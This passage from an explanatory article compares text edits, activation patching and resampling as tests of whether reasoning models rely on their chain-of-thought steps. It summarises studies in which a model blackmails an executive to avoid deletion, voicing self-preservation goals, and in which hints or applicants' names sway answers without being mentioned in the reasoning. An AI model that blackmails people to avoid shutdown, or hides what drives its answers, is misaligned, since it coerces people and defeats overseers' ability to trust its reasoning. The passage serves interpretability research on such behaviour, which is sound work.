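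Garcia presents one experiment as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' method, but Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after a mistake, so no old answer line remained. The confound mainly affects tests that leave the end of a finished chain in place. It doesn't explain the results of the text edits in the lookup experiment, where the model also wrote everything after the edited step.

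### Letting the model supply the new sentence

A hand-edited sentence may not fit what comes before it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario where a model acts as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to delete it, and it sometimes blackmails him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar ideas into the model's reasoning. They wrote some by hand, took others from different models or from other chains by the same model, and sampled the rest from the model at the point of insertion.

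The first three kinds of inserted sentence barely changed the rate of blackmail. The sampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the sentences from the other sources had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of the sampled ones.

The advantage didn't hold in math problems, where 32% of sampled sentences had no visible effect, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. Sampled sentences may also contain more relevant content. For example, after the model considered a far-fetched way to stop the deletion, one sampled sentence called the idea speculative, while a typical handwritten one just said that the model wasn't sure.

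A transformer computes its activations from the tokens, so "Step 1: Dasko" leads to the same activations whether the model or an experimenter wrote it. Sampling helps by selecting sentences that the model might write itself, so it is most useful for open-ended decisions, where many continuations are plausible. In the Zorvan problem, an experimenter might need thousands of samples before the model wrote "Dasko", and the resulting transcript would be the same as one edited by hand.

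To measure the importance of a sentence that the model has already written, Macar and colleagues resample from that point:

1. Keep the text before the sentence.
2. Have the model write the rest 100 times.
3. Select the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Compare their outcomes with those that follow the original sentence.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the probability of outcome a with the original sentence and p′(a) is its probability without it, then

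importance = Σ p′(a) log[p′(a) / p(a)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes. An importance of 0 means that replacing the sentence doesn't change the probabilities.

### Removing an idea that comes back

If researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may write the same idea a few lines later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore look for the most similar sentence in the new continuation. If it is similar enough, they resample from there, and they repeat this until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

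Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. Their importance was only about 0.001–0.003, which would correspond to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in an evenly balanced choice between two outcomes. Sentences containing a plan of action were more important. All the categories had looked about equally important before the experimenters accounted for ideas that returned.

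The result for plans is less informative than it seems. A model that is about to blackmail someone will usually write a plan to do so, so selecting continuations without a plan also selects for those without blackmail. Plans would then look important even if the model had decided before writing them. The same selection would tend to exaggerate the importance of self-preservation, so its low score is more convincing. But that score measures only the effect of written statements. The prompt still tells the model about the deletion, and a motive could affect its decision without appearing in the text, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge.

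### Following a hint that the text doesn't mention

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to trace the influence of a hint. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions that included a professor's opinion favoring a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common, and for each picked a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They cut the chain after each sentence, moved the part before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

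The more of the chain Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any particular sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so the hint seems to have made it less likely to reconsider. They call this nudged reasoning, because the hint biases many small choices instead of fixing the answer at the start.

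The gradual increase doesn't by itself show that the hint shaped every sentence. Any chain that ends in answer B, even one that reached B without a hint, will tend to lead to B more often as more of it is in place. Moving unhinted chains with the same wrong answer would provide a baseline. The difference in how often the model wrote "Wait" is better evidence because it comes from all the chains, not just those the experimenters picked.

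A related analysis examined how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose resumes differed only in the name. Across eight resumes, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the average gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and those typical of White men. This figure is a statistical estimate made without resampling, so an internal bias could have caused both the sentences and the decisions. Together with Zaman and Srivastava's results on hints, it still suggests that written reasoning can transmit an influence that the model doesn't mention there.

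### Why text edits beat patches in one study and not in another

In the lookup experiment, editing the text produced the predicted answer more often than patching did (88.2% against 76.9%). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps, and advise treating results from text edits as upper bounds. But in Kang and colleagues' addition experiment, the second sum changed to match a text edit only 21.1% of the time, while patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly succeeded, so text edits don't always give an upper bound.

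The tasks differ in ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Lookup | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| How the model could recover the original value | Search the prompt for the right fact | Do an easy sum, or use the earlier copy of the number |
| What contradicts the edit | One fact among many in the prompt | An unedited copy just before it, as well as the question |
| What the text edit leaves in place | The facts in the prompt | The question, the earlier sum and the first copy |
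| What the patch also leaves in place | Traces of the old name from lower layers | Traces of the old number from lower layers |

A text edit replaces the old value at every layer, but the model can compare the new value with its surroundings from the first layer on. A mid-layer patch can bypass these early checks, but later positions may already have read the old value in earlier layers.

The edited number also sits beside an unedited copy, and Kang and colleagues' results with frozen attention suggest that the model shifts attention away from the edited one. In lookups, the contradiction is harder to find, so the traces that a patch leaves may matter more. The lookup patch was also limited because the experimenters could align only part of two names that had different numbers of tokens, while a text edit always replaced the whole name. The studies used different models too, so the tasks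 may not explain all of the difference.

A model's ability to report an edit is a poor guide to whether it reacts to one. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four large reasoning models whether someone had changed their reasoning. The models did no better than chance without a warning that this was possible, and generally only slightly better than chance with one. When told that a change had occurred, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but almost never located a reworded or deleted one. These results don't contradict the addition experiment, because a model can attend less to a number without being able to report that anyone changed it.

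Two invented models show why neither test sets a limit on the other. In both, an ordinary step adds 5 logits to the answer it implies, and the prompt adds 2 to the original answer. The first model doesn't react to edits, but a patch leaves traces of the old step worth 4 logits. The second reduces an edited step's contribution to 1, and a patch leaves traces worth only 1. The new answer's lead is then:

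| Intervention | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Patch | 5 − 2 − 4 = −1 | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 |

A positive lead means the answer changes. The two models rely on the step equally on ordinary runs, but editing the text changes the answer only in the first model, and patching changes it only in the second. The patch's result could be even higher if the donor activation stores an answer, and lower if the patch is made at a later layer.

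Subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't make the two tests comparable either, because the gap between their success rates varies. In lookups, it was 20.2 percentage points on two-hop problems and 6.6 on six-hop problems. Since the patch's success rate stayed between 75% and 79%, the text edit's rate must have fallen from at least 95% to about 86% or less. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate dependence most on easy problems, but the figures are equally consistent with patches missing more of it on those problems.

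### What agreement adds

If a text edit and a patch both change the model's answer from "Tibra" to "Ulmen", the result is hard to explain by either test's weakness. The text edit can't have worked by copying an answer stored in the donor activation, and the patch is less likely to have worked because the model responded unusually to visibly altered text. On open-ended tasks, resampling adds evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a sentence the model would never write. These tests are most useful together when each predicts a specific answer.

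Agreement among interventions that a step has no effect is much weaker evidence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares four interventions on single steps: deleting the step, replacing it with filler, rewording it, and replacing its activations with averages from unrelated chains. The results were highly correlated, and most interventions had no meaningful effect on whether the model could reach the correct answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the needed information from other steps. All four interventions can therefore show no effect for a step that the model does use.

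Text edits and patches also share the problem of making a step disagree with the prompt. An answer line left at the end of a finished chain can hide the effect of either one just as easily. Testing only problems that the model originally solved biases both results in the same way.

Two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because some tests measure different things. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that didn't mention an influential hint and replaced each with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The answers that changed had depended on the text, even though it omitted the hint.
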